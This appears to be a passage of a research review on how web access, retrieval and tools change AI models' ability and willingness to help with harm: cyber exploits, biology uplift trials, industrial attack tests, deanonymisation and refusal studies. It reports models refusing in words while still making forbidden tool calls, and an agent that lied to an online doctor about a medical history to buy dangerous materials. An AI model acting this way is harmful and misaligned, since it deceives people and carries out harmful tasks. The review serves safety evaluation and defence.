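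The agents may have had little use for the description because they already had the repaired program. A repair changes the faulty part of the program, so it reveals much about the flaw. When the researchers withheld the repaired version on 20 tasks, GPT-5.6 exploited the flaw in 10% of attempts rather than 25% and triggered it in 55% rather than 90%, while the average cost rose from $31 to $37. The researchers also reviewed all 26 successful attempts in the main test and found that information from the repair had led directly to the flaw in 17 of them. GPT-5.6 therefore still depended on published information, but it could get much of it from a software update that wasn't written to explain the flaw.

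### What the Astra system card adds

A developer could estimate how much search helps a model by giving it the same test with search on and then off. The system card for GPT-6 Astra includes tests under both conditions, but they are different tests, so comparing their scores would not show the effect of search. OpenAI kept Astra offline for a test on 869 known flaws and gave it a description of each. It allowed web access when its experts had the model attack a browser and an operating system, and in a test where the model predicted how well modified viral shells would package.

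Two of the card's biology tests are more informative about stored knowledge. In both, the model has to find and correct mistakes in laboratory protocols. One test uses well-known published protocols, and the other uses protocols that scientists wrote down from their own practice and that aren't available online. If Astra depended on remembering the protocols, it should do better on the published ones. It scored 41% on those and 48% on the unpublished ones, or 45% and 63% if refusals count as correct answers. The two tests have different questions, so the gap between the scores doesn't show how much publication matters. But simple recall can't explain Astra's score on the unpublished protocols, since they weren't available online to be learned.

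Astra must have been drawing on a general understanding of laboratory work, which also comes from its weights. The four-cell design doesn't capture this well, because researchers can remove a fact, or choose one that the model has never seen, without affecting the general skill. Y₀₀ can therefore be high in a strong model. The card reports an extreme case from a test that involved working out how compiled programs function. The test's creators had developed the programs privately, so the models could not have recalled the answers or found them online. Astra solved 99.2% of the 262 problems within four attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%.

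### Why stronger models need fewer documents and use them better

A skilled model can often work out what it would otherwise look up, and it has to do so for previously unknown flaws, which no document describes. In OpenAI's browser test, Astra found several such flaws and combined them into a working attack on a test version in 29 hours, then adapted it to the official release in another 12. It may have looked up general techniques along the way.

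More reasoning can also make up for missing information. Wijayadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 on 20 flaws with its step-by-step reasoning turned off and then at maximum, keeping the weights and files the same. It triggered 6 flaws and exploited none without reasoning, but triggered 18 and exploited 5 with it. The average cost rose from $2.33 to $31.42. An attacker who can't find a helpful document may therefore be able to pay for more reasoning instead.

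Stronger models also get more out of the documents they have. In the coding study by Chen and colleagues, a larger and a smaller model from the Qwen family had nearly equal pass rates on Ibis without documentation, at 23% and 22%. With the right page, the larger one reached 88% and the smaller one 63%. The larger model had hardly any advantage in stored knowledge of the library, but it was much better at applying what it read. Stored knowledge also made models less dependent on the quality of the page. When the researchers deleted parts of the documentation or introduced errors, pass rates fell by an average of 5% to 10% for Pandas, depending on the model, and by 11% to 16% for the little-used libraries.

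Some models get no benefit from a description of a flaw. Fang and colleagues gave the same descriptions to GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models, and none exploited any of the flaws. Progress since then shows how much depends on the model. The standard task in *CyberGym* supplies a description, and the best of the eleven models in its main comparison in 2025 succeeded 17.9% of the time. By June 2026, GPT-5.5-Cyber had reached 85.6%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. Some of that gain may come from contamination and better software around the models, but the descriptions hadn't become more helpful.

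Background knowledge also helps an agent decide what to look for, as it did with the gateway in Monterrey. An experiment that gives every model the right page doesn't measure this advantage, so it probably understates how much stored knowledge adds to a browsing agent's ability.

As models improve, they get more from each document but need it less. Documents may therefore matter most to models of middling ability, which can follow a description but couldn't manage without one. The results for known flaws fit this pattern. GPT-3.5 gained nothing from a description, GPT-4 gained 80 points, and GPT-5.6 gained nothing. But GPT-5.6 faced different flaws and had the repaired programs to work from, so the comparison is only suggestive. To test the pattern, researchers would have to run weak, middling and strong models on the same recent flaws, with and without the published information.

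## What does an agent add for someone who could read the same pages?

Tests that compare a model's performance with and without a document leave out the user, who also has a search engine. If an agent can find a page on the open web, a person usually can too, so the agent may add very little.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dangerous biology out of their models' training data as a safeguard. They worried that a search tool could supply the missing knowledge, but added in a footnote that the model would then probably offer limited uplift, since people could use the search tool without the model.

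An agent adds little when someone needs only a single fact from a page they could read themselves. For their open-book test, O'Brien and colleagues wanted questions that non-experts would find hard unaided but trivial with a paper's abstract. For such questions, a model saves only the time it takes to find the abstract. The same is true of a default password in a manual, once someone knows which manual to open.

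Most harmful projects need more than access to the pages. A person may not know what to search for, may misunderstand what they read, or may need weeks to read it all. Sometimes no single page contains the useful answer, and the person has to compare many pages to find it. Researchers can measure how much an agent could help with these difficulties.

### Trials on paper

In a human uplift trial, researchers give everyone the same task and the same internet access, but give only some people a model. The uplift is

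U = P(success with internet and model) − P(success with internet alone)

Both groups can read the documents, so U measures what a model adds for someone who already has them, whether through stored knowledge, better searching or clearer explanation. Unlike the four-cell design, it doesn't measure how much the documents themselves help.

RAND, an American research organisation, published an early trial of this kind in 2024. Fifteen teams planned a biological attack on paper, after being randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two sets of plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance would still have produced a gap at least that large about 64%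 of the time. But 15 teams could have revealed only a very large effect, and the models dated from the summer of 2023, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran a much larger trial with an unreleased model. Their 527 participants wrote plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Nobody could have completed a degree in a relevant subject, but everyone except the participants planning nuclear attacks needed at least one college-level course in one. One group had the model from the start, another had only a search engine, and a third wrote a plan with the search engine on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. The researchers could therefore distinguish help with writing a plan from help with improving one. Subject experts graded each plan four to six times without knowing whether its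 author had used the model.

The researchers defined "material" uplift in advance. On at least one measure of quality, the model had to produce a statistically significant gain of at least 10% of the scale, both for people writing a plan from scratch and for people revising one. Only the radiological plans met this standard. In chemistry, the model helped with the operational side of revised plans but not with the science, and the researchers found no material uplift in the biological or nuclear plans.

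That standard is strict, so the biology result does not rule out a smaller benefit. It is still decent evidence for the objection, because the model's guidance was good. The experts rated it as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemistry cases they assessed and 19% of the biology cases. In chemistry, people with this guidance did not write technically better plans than people with a search engine. Before wider release, the developers trained the model not to give the kinds of help that had worried them and updated its content filters. When they repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

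A trial that used test questions instead of plans found a far larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with language models to novices with only the internet, on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Average accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and over 17% with a model, and the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with a model (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting lab work, the internet group averaged 5.1% and the model group 27.7%. On one coding task, the scores were 16.7% and 77.8%.

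The internet group could look up the answers and got about one in twenty right, which is evidence against the idea that anyone could find them. Much of what the virology test covers is practical knowledge that specialists rarely write down, so the models' advantage there probably came more from their weights than from faster reading. But the scores don't show how much the novices understood, because a person can score well by copying the model's answers. Copying works better on a question with one right answer than on a long plan, where each mistake affects the later steps.

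### A trial in a real laboratory

A good answer may be of little use to someone who lacks the laboratory skills to act on it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had hardly any laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory in Massachusetts, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks included growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Together, the tasks represented the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

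The researchers gave participants goals but no protocols. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with all AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They had the models' safety classifiers switched off, so the trial measured what the models could contribute rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

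Five people in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, as did four in the group with models (5.2%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models seriously hindering people or more than doubling their success rate. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, because far fewer people completed the tasks than expected. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%.

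The groups differed more on smaller steps. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the group with models than in the internet group. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that a model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so a modest benefit is likely but not certain.

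Access to the public pages wasn't enough for most participants. Of the 76 people who had the internet but no model, 71 failed, though they could read every public protocol and watch every video. The main result, that people who also had a model did no better, therefore supports the objection less than it first appears to.

The participants' experience helps explain why the models added so little. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to keep a dish sterile. The models often gave participants incorrect sequences and the wrong reagents for assembling DNA. Participants with models placed their first orders for materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. Heavy users of the models did no better at growing cells than light users.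 Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

Novices have trouble noticing when a model is wrong, so the same answer may be more useful to a trained biologist. Models have also improved a great deal since the trial. GPT-5 became available only on day 28, and several generations have followed. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

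### Industrial tests: mostly a matter of time

No comparable trial exists for attacks on industrial equipment, but three security companies published laboratory tests in the autumn of 2026. None of the tests had a control group of people working without AI, so they show what models can do but give only indirect evidence of what they add.

Frenos tested ten unnamed models on planning attacks against industrial systems. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company ran nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 of which were attempts at complete plans. Booz Allen, a large American consulting firm, tested models in an isolated laboratory in Virginia that imitated a factory, with hundreds of office and industrial devices. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the models achieved all eight objectives, and in the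 last test they took control of a robotic arm and moved it. Researchers at Forescout used Claude to adapt an attack they had already developed for one industrial controller so that it would work on a similar one.

| Test | What the models received | What they achieved | Human involvement and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frenos | Information about potential targets | Complete plans in 5.2% to about 90% of attempts, depending on the model | Tested planning only, with a simple setup |
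| Booz Allen | The boundaries of the network, but no code, engineering documents or guidance | All eight objectives, with one run going from the perimeter to the control zone in just over 16 minutes | Models waited for human approval before any physical action |
| Forescout | A working attack on a similar device, but no source code | A working attack on the new device after eight hours and more than $500 | A researcher had to steer, and a later attempt to extend the attack destroyed the device |

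Booz Allen's result is the most relevant to the objection. The models mainly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords, and Pogorelec notes that a skilled engineer could have done the same. But the models were faster, with one run combining discovery, research, programming and troubleshooting that used to take several specialists days. Dragos reached much the same conclusion about the Monterrey intrusion.

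An agent mostly saves a specialist time. Someone who needs an hour per target instead of a week can try many more targets, including small utilities that would never have been worth a week's effort. Defenders also have less time to respond. A plant's staff can hardly investigate an alert and decide what to do in 16 minutes, although firewalls and other defences did slow the models in Booz Allen's laboratory, and one controller initially rejected a stop command.

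The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which belongs to the US Department of Energy and doesn't sell security services, built an automated system that reconstructs attacks so that defenders can practise against them. In a simulated test on a water treatment plant, its researchers used the system to prepare defences against an attack with more than 100 steps. PNNL (2026) reports that this took three hours, whereas reconstructing such an attack would typically have taken weeks. The time saving applies to the plant's owner as much as to an intruder.

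The results from Frenos are harder to interpret. Three models produced successful plans in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that the company considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%, compared with 36.2% for the best foreign open-weight model and 5.2% for the best American one. Some models may have scored poorly because they refused to help and others because they couldn't plan, but nobody outside the company can check this without knowing which models were tested.

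A spread this wide is less surprising for complete plans than it would be for single steps. If a plan has n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole plan succeeds with probability pⁿ. With ten steps, a model that is 74% reliable at each step completes about 5% of its plans. At 90% per step it completes about 35%, and at 99% about 90%. Real plans don't have independent steps, since a good planner notices and corrects mistakes. Still, a model that looks useless at whole plans may need only a moderate improvement at each step to become good at them. For the same reason, a person who is fairly good at every part of a job may almost never finish it.

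Forescout's test cost $536 (Paganini, 2026, *$536 and 8 Hours*), of which more than $500 went on the final stage of development (TechRadar, 2026, *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*). That is much less than a specialist's salary, but the test still needed a specialist. One of the researchers told Cybersecurity Dive that Claude did not build the attack by itself and needed human help to decide what to attack and how. Forescout concluded that the difficulty, cost and expertise involved would make most attackers prefer something easier for now. TechRadar adds that a few hundred dollars is negligible for a government.

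This may change soon. The first model the researchers tried, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could crash the second controller but not take it over, and they succeeded only after switching to the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* reports that in a separate series of Forescout tests, 93% of 50 models failed to develop a working attack in 2025. In 2026, every new model completed the basic research tasks, and half produced a simple attack without human help. According to Woollacott (2026), in *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*, Forescout expects that AI-assisted attacks on controllers could become a significant threat.

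All three companies profit when utilities and factories worry about such attacks. Booz Allen's *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises the company's laboratories and more than 500 completed security assessments of industrial sites. Forescout's account is the easiest to believe because it includes the researcher's help, the dead ends and the ruined controller. The claim that Booz Allen's models replaced days of specialist work would be stronger if the company had also timed engineers in the same laboratory.

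### How harmless facts add up

Some information becomes sensitive only in combination, and the objection considers public pages only one at a time. In a town of 10,000 people, knowing that someone is a woman leaves about 5,000 candidates. Her birthday, without the year, reduces them to about 14. Adding the year of birth usually leaves only her, though none of the three facts is secret or identifies her by itself. If ages are spread evenly over 80 years, there are 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 possible combinations of sex and date of birth, so roughly 84% of residents have a combination that nobody else in town shares.

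People scatter facts like these across the internet. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how well language models could piece them together. They used accounts whose true matches they already knew, such as users of the technology forum Hacker News who also had LinkedIn profiles. At a setting where 90% of the proposed matches were correct, their best system linked 68% of the accounts, while the best method without a language model linked almost none. A dedicated investigator could do the same for one person within hours, so the posts had never been truly anonymous. The people who wrote them were protected because hardly anyone would spend that much time identifying them.

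The work of comparing documents with one another grows faster than the number of documents. A set of 1,000 profiles contains 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, and at a minute per pair, a person would need more than four years of full-time work to compare them all. So although anyone could look up a single profile, comparing the whole set by hand is impractical.

Something similar can happen with equipment. A job advertisement might mention which control system a plant uses, a supplier's press release might describe its last upgrade, and a security advisory might list the versions with a known flaw. Each document has a good reason to be public, but an attacker learns more from the three together than from any one alone. Gupta and colleagues see language models as dangerous partly because they may reduce the skill and judgement a non-expert needs to turn scattered information into a coherent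 plan.

Their own results suggest that planning is harder than matching profiles. The model gave material help with plans in only one of the four domains, and agents have done poorly in tests where they must organise what they have found into a finished product. A wrong match doesn't affect the others, because each pair is a separate decision, but one false fact in a plan can ruin everything that depends on it. The evidence for the combination effect is therefore stronger for surveillance and choosing targets than for complicated projects.

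### What reading does not provide

An attacker also needs access. The Monterrey attacker had an AI model and the vendor's documentation but got no further than a login page. The companies that tested industrial attacks made access much easier in advance. Forescout had the controller on its own bench, and Frenos supplied information about the targets. Booz Allen's models did have to get past defences, but in a laboratory where no one would report the intrusion to the police.

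Getting equipment is a separate problem. Forescout's researchers could destroy a controller because they owned it. An attacker who practises on the victim's controller risks breaking it too early and alerting the owner, while practising in private means buying the device first. Hong and colleagues supplied a laboratory, reagents and cells, and excluded the work of acquiring them. Most people who want to use a chatbot to do harm have none of these things, and a supplier may question them before a sale, whereas they can read a website without being questioned.

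A lack of practical skill held back both groups in that laboratory. Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, even though they were given a laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks as separate exercises rather than as one continuous project. More reading would have helped some participants, but others needed practice or someone beside them who could point out that the cells looked unhealthy.

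The need to understand machinery may turn out to be a weaker barrier. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) discusses about forty attacks on industrial organisations that the security company Kaspersky recorded in the second quarter of 2026. Most were ordinary phishing, backdoors and ransomware. In the handful that reached the machinery, the outcome depended on whether the attacker understood it well enough to break it. One attacker with that understanding destroyed the compressors at an Israeli food producer, and engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the refrigeration system.

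This kind of understanding, unlike physical skill, is largely knowledge, and manuals and textbooks contain much of it. In Booz Allen's laboratory, a model that had received no engineering documents recognised from network traffic alone that one device was critical to safety, much as Claude had identified the gateway in Monterrey.

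## Does web access make a model more willing to help with harm?

Some of the tests described so far used models with safeguards switched off, so they show only what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Ordinary customers use models that developers have trained to refuse harmful requests, so the danger also depends on how often a model complies with them anyway. Several research groups have found that models comply more often when they can search the web or are given a web page.

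### Ability and willingness

A model's ability is what it can do when it tries, and its willingness is how often it tries instead of refusing. For a given set of harmful requests,

P(useful harmful answer) = P(model complies) × P(answer is useful | model complies)

Retrieving a page that contains the answer makes a model more able to help with harm. Retrieving almost any page might also make it more willing to help, if having something to read and summarise makes it less likely to refuse.

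Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of a set of harmful questions but complies with only 10% of the questions, regardless of whether it knows the answer. It gives useful answers to 6%. Now suppose that, when given a page that contains none of the answers, it complies with half the questions and gives useful answers to 30%. A researcher who looked only at the scores would attribute the 24-point gain to information on the page, although all the knowledge came from the model's weights. The four-cell design has this weakness whenever the questions are harmful, because it counts both refusals and gaps in knowledge as failures.

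The two factors also call for different remedies. Unlearning and data filtering reduce ability, while refusal training reduces willingness.

### Refusals with and without search

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, tested GPT-4o-mini and four open-weight models that are small by current standards (3 to 7 billion parameters). They tested the ordinary version of each model, which is trained to refuse harmful requests, with and without access to Wikipedia or the web. For the open-weight models, they added an "uncensored" version with weights altered to suppress refusals.

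Two of their tests concerned harm. One used 200 unsafe prompts from a collection called XSTest. The other used 250 tasks from SafeArena, a 2025 benchmark for web agents that covers misinformation, illegal activity, harassment, cybercrime and social bias. Another AI model graded the responses, with a safety score of 5 for the safest. These are the averages for the four open-weight models, using one of the two web agents that Yu and colleagues built:

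| Version | Refusals, XSTest | Refusals, SafeArena | Safety score, XSTest | Safety score, SafeArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no search | 97% | 87% | 4.90 | 4.53 |
| Ordinary, with web search | 75% | 62% | 4.55 | 3.74 |
| The same, with safety instructions | 84% | 70% | 4.64 | 4.07 |
| Uncensored, no search | 52% | 35% | 3.67 | 3.13 |

Web search lowered the models' refusal rates roughly halfway to those of their uncensored versions. Yu and colleagues go further in their abstract, saying that ordinary models with retrieval often behave more unsafely than uncensored models without it, but this is true mainly of their tests of social bias. On one of these tests, a Llama model with web search refused 46% of the time, while its uncensored version refused 74% of the time.

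The safety instructions were to consider ethical, legal and safety concerns before searching and to check the answer afterwards. They restored about 40% of the lost refusals on XSTest and a third on SafeArena. Results varied a good deal between setups. With the other web agent, the instructions returned the Llama model's refusal rate on SafeArena to its original 82%.

Among four Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, access to Wikipedia reduced refusals less in the larger ones. On SafeArena, refusals fell from 82% to 24% in the smallest model and from 91% to 70% in the largest. On XSTest, the largest model's refusals fell only from 100% to 94%. Refusals fell at every size, but leading commercial models are probably much larger than any of these, and the trend gives some reason to expect a smaller effect in them.

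A single retrieved document caused most of the change, and neither further searches nor a better search method made much difference. Web access did not make answers to 250 harmless prompts less safe. Yu and colleagues suggest that an agent's instructions to search and answer make the model focus more on completing a task and less on judging whether it should.

They also tested Operator, a commercial browsing agent from OpenAI, which refused 79% of the XSTest prompts, while a chat model without tools refused 97%. OpenAI had trained a special model for Operator, so web access may not explain the whole difference. In *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) counted refusals by keyword. Standalone models failed to refuse 2% to 19% of one set of harmful questions, compared with 49% to 89% when the models ran as research agents.

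### The same page, pasted or fetched

When an agent searches freely, it's hard to tell which part of the process weakens its refusals, because each model may choose different pages. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) fixed the pages in advance. They paired 320 harmful requests from an existing benchmark with 1,405 real web pages, up to five for each request. The pages ranged from ones that opposed the requested behaviour, such as safety warnings and fact-checks, to ones that directly enabled it.

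They tested eight open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o graded each response from 1, a full refusal, to 5, full compliance.

| How the model got the page | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Page pasted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| Page fetched by the agent in response to the harmful request | 2.66 |
| Page fetched first, harmful request made afterwards | 2.44 |

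The share of responses that scored 3 or more rose from 28.7% without a page to 47.1% when the agent fetched one. Most of the increase in the mean score came from having the page. Pasting it in added 0.67 points, and having the agent fetch it added another 0.19. The difference between fetching and pasting was statistically significant in five models, while the other three did about equally badly either way.

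The rise also varied by type of request and was largest for cybercrime, at 1.50 points. A quarter of the requests asked for copyrighted text, which the models often reproduced even without a page.

Pages that enabled the behaviour produced the most harmful responses, with a mean grade of 2.91. But even pages that opposed it raised the mean from 1.80 to 2.25, which Nawal and colleagues call the Safe Source Paradox. This is a 25% increase in the average grade, not in the number of requests the models complied with. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. A complete refusal scores 1, so the average distance from complete refusal rose by 56%, from 0.80 to 1.25. The 0.45-point difference, a little under half a step on the grading scale, is easier to interpret.

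The increase depended on the subject of the page. When the researchers substituted pages on unrelated subjects, mean harmfulness fell to 1.72, slightly below the score with no page, so calling a tool or having more text to read can't by itself explain the increase.

### Where the harmful content came from

In one example from Nawal and colleagues, a model was asked to alter a Wikipedia article so that it made a false claim of genocide, with citations that looked reputable. The model refused when it had no web page to read, but when it was given a fact-check that debunked the claim, it wrote the false passage and cited sources that didn't appear in the fact-check. It had either invented those citations or drawn them from its weights.

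To see how common this was, the researchers examined 100 requests for each of two Qwen models. An opposing page had made the response more harmful in 26 cases for one model and 28 for the other. The same grader scored the pages in these cases 2.35 and 1.93 on average, and the responses 4.15 and 4.29. About nine in ten of the three-word sequences in the responses were absent from the pages. That figure means little by itself, because a close paraphrase would also contain many new sequences, but paraphrasing less easily explains the gap in harmfulness.

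The researchers also had each model answer the same requests with its refusals suppressed and no page provided, to find out what it already knew. In most of the cases they could compare, the model's response with the page resembled this answer more than it resembled the page. When given an opposing page, models also responded much more harmfully to requests they could fulfil from their weights than to requests they couldn't. For the larger Qwen model, mean harmfulness was 4.15 and 2.25, respectively.

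A further test measured how likely a response was to begin like a refusal. For the smaller Qwen model, the probability was 83% without a page and 18% with a page that argued against the harmful behaviour. It rose back to 65% when the researchers replaced the words specific to the harmful subject but kept the warnings. They conclude that reading about a subject can activate what the model has stored about it, even if the page opposes the harmful behaviour.

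If the paper is right, retrieval can release stored knowledge as well as supply new knowledge. Taking dangerous documents off the web would do little about this effect, because a fact-check or an emergency plan can trigger it. Removing the knowledge from the model's weights might do more. But this part of the evidence comes from two models in one family and a few dozen cases. The paper's figures are also inconsistent: it counts only 26 and 28 affected requests out of 100 for the two models, then reports using 50 per model from the same 100 in the refusal test.

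### How general is the paradox?

Nawal and colleagues tested eight models, and the four Qwen models account for most of the paradox. Opposing pages raised the mean score by 0.70 points in the Qwen models and by 0.20 in the other four, though the score fell slightly in one of those, Gemma.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) found much the same pattern in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, using a different method. With Claude's help, they wrote harmful questions that specific Wikipedia passages answered. They tested five open-weight models with no page, the page that held the answer, pages on the same topic that lacked it, and unrelated pages. Pages with the answer made responses more harmful in all five models. Pages on the same topic without the answer clearly did so only in Qwen. The two studies agree on all three models they both tested.

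They also measured accuracy on harmless questions, which helps to separate ability from willingness:

| Model | Harmless questions, page with answer | Harmful questions, no page | Harmful questions, page with answer | Harmful questions, page on topic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90.1% | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.8% | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 84.4% | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% |
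| Phi-4 14B | 91.9% | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4% | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% |

Results on the harmless questions show that all five models could find an answer on a page. Phi and Llama gave the right answer less than half as often when the question was harmful, and unwillingness probably explains most of that gap. Qwen and Ministral answered harmful questions at least as accurately as harmless ones, so their safety training seems to have held them back very little when the page contained the answer. However, the harmful questions may have been easier, which would hide some reluctance.

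Qwen's results also complicate the idea that retrieval releases useful knowledge. With pages on the topic, Qwen became more willing to say something dangerous, and its responses were graded as more harmful, but its accuracy rose only from 15.9% to 17.3%. A false claim or an abusive message can do harm without being accurate, whereas faulty technical instructions may be useless. Nawal and colleagues used requests of both kinds, and their grader judged whether a response broke the rules, not whether it would work.

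Nawal and colleagues also tested opposing pages on six commercial models. The mean score rose in all six when copyright requests were excluded. On those requests, the pages mostly made the models refuse more. The increase was under 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. Newer models have replaced all six. The increase seems fairly general, but it can be tiny in well-trained models.

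### A two-step remedy, and filters

A remedy that Nawal and colleagues call DEFER produced the lowest score with a page, 2.44. The agent first fetches the page under a neutral instruction and receives the user's actual request only in the next turn. Seven of the eight models gave less harmful responses this way. The researchers think a model is less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has begun work on it by fetching a page, an effect they call commitment bias.

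Adding a harmless greeting before the usual combined request produced only about a third of the improvement, so the extra turn, which gives the model a moment to reconsider, doesn't seem to explain all of it. DEFER also raised the models' accuracy on trivia questions from 68.5% to 85.0%, perhaps because they could focus on the question once the page was already there.

The remedy removes only about a quarter of the increase over having no page. In DeepSeek-V3, it raised the share of harmful responses from 23.1% to 32.7%. It also suits only systems that can identify the page to fetch before they process the request, such as an assistant that answers questions about a link the user has pasted in. A browsing agent has to read the request first to determine what to search for.

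The researchers also tested several ways of filtering what went into or came out of the models, using a safety classifier called Llama Guard for most of them:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Checking pages before the agent reads them | Flagged 18.8% of opposing pages and 39.4% of enabling ones |
| Checking the request and page together | Flagged 86.1% of harmful pairs and none of 488 harmless ones |
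| Replacing the page with a summary | Cut the agent's excess harmfulness by about a third |
| Giving the agent only the most relevant passages | Made almost no difference |
| Checking the response before the user sees it | Cut harmful responses from 46.4% to 5.1% |

Checking pages by themselves works badly because most of them, such as a building's evacuation plan, are harmless in isolation. Checking the page and the request together worked much better, mostly because of the request. Checking the request alone flagged 97.1% of the harmful cases, and adding the page made detection slightly worse. When the request gave no sign of harmful intent, the combined check flagged only 35.0% of the same pages.

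Checking the response was by far the most effective measure, but it also blocked 21% to 25% of the agent's acceptable responses. Every request in this test was harmful, so the figure doesn't show how often the filter would block acceptable responses to ordinary users, for whom a rate that high would be a serious problem.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

An agent could avoid all this by declining to fetch the page. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested how often that happens. They gave seven open-weight models a web address with either a harmful request or an instruction to summarise the page. The models fetched the page for 8% to 90% of the harmful requests, depending on the model, and for at least 95% of the harmless ones. Three commercial models fetched it for 21% to 44% of the harmful requests. They clearly took the purpose into account, but not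 reliably.

After fetching a page for a harmful request, the open-weight models gave a harmful response 74.5% of the time on average. But one Mistral model fetched a page for only 8% of the harmful requests and still gave harmful responses to 67% of all harmful requests, mostly from stored knowledge. Measured only by the share of all requests that led to a fetch and then a harmful response, it would have ranked as the safest of the seven models.

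In a third of the harmful fetches, the model refused the request in writing but still opened the page in the same turn. Nawal and colleagues cite BrowserART, a benchmark that Priyanshu Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2024, as evidence that models trained to refuse in chat can become less safe when they control a browser.

A model may refuse a request in writing but still make the tool call. This does little damage if the tool only opens a page, but it matters more if the tool can send a message or change a record. In *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), GPT-5.2 made a forbidden tool call alongside 79.3% of its written refusals when its instructions encouraged tool use. Some of those calls may have been exploratory steps before it decided to refuse. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports that a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted how safe its tool calls were. In the worst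 cases, models acted unsafely on 66% of the requests they had refused in chat.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause of lower refusal rates by changing one thing at a time. Telling eight open-weight models that they were agents had little effect. Showing them the available tools reduced refusals in all eight, even when they were told to reply in words. Telling them to use the tools reduced refusals further. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 94% to 40% and then to 10%, while Gemma 4 12B's fell only from 94% to 85% and then to 78%.

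The models still recognised harmful requests. Rodríguez and colleagues could detect from the models' internal activations whether a request was harmful, but when tools were available, this signal had to be considerably stronger before a model refused. Developers may therefore be able to train agents to search safely without reteaching them what counts as harmful.

These experiments used many kinds of tools, so they can't show how much web search contributes. They do suggest that browsing agents refuse less often partly because they have tools at all, apart from any effect of the web pages they read.

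### Leading commercial agents

Researchers have published little about how web access affects refusals in the leading commercial models of 2026, partly because the tests can violate the providers' terms of service. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left commercial models out of their benchmark because they feared a ban, and encouraged researchers with internal access to run it and publish the results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could easily run the simplest version by giving their newest models the same harmful requests with search on and off.

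Most of the available evidence on commercial agents is about carrying out tasks. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) connected commercial and open-weight models to real phones and gave them 50 harmful tasks in ordinary apps, including fraud, harassment and buying dangerous materials. The requests were in plain language, with no attempt to disguise their purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 43 of the tasks. In a separate run, Claude Opus 4.8 invented a medical history, obtained a prescription from an online doctor and paid for the order.

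These were requests for action, which most of the retrieval studies lack, and they involved real apps and people. But Sun and colleagues didn't test the same models on equivalent requests in ordinary chat, so their results don't show how much phone access made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. They also asked models to judge whether the instructions were harmful. One small open-weight model classified 68.8% of the instructions as harmful, yet carried out almost all of them when given them as tasks.

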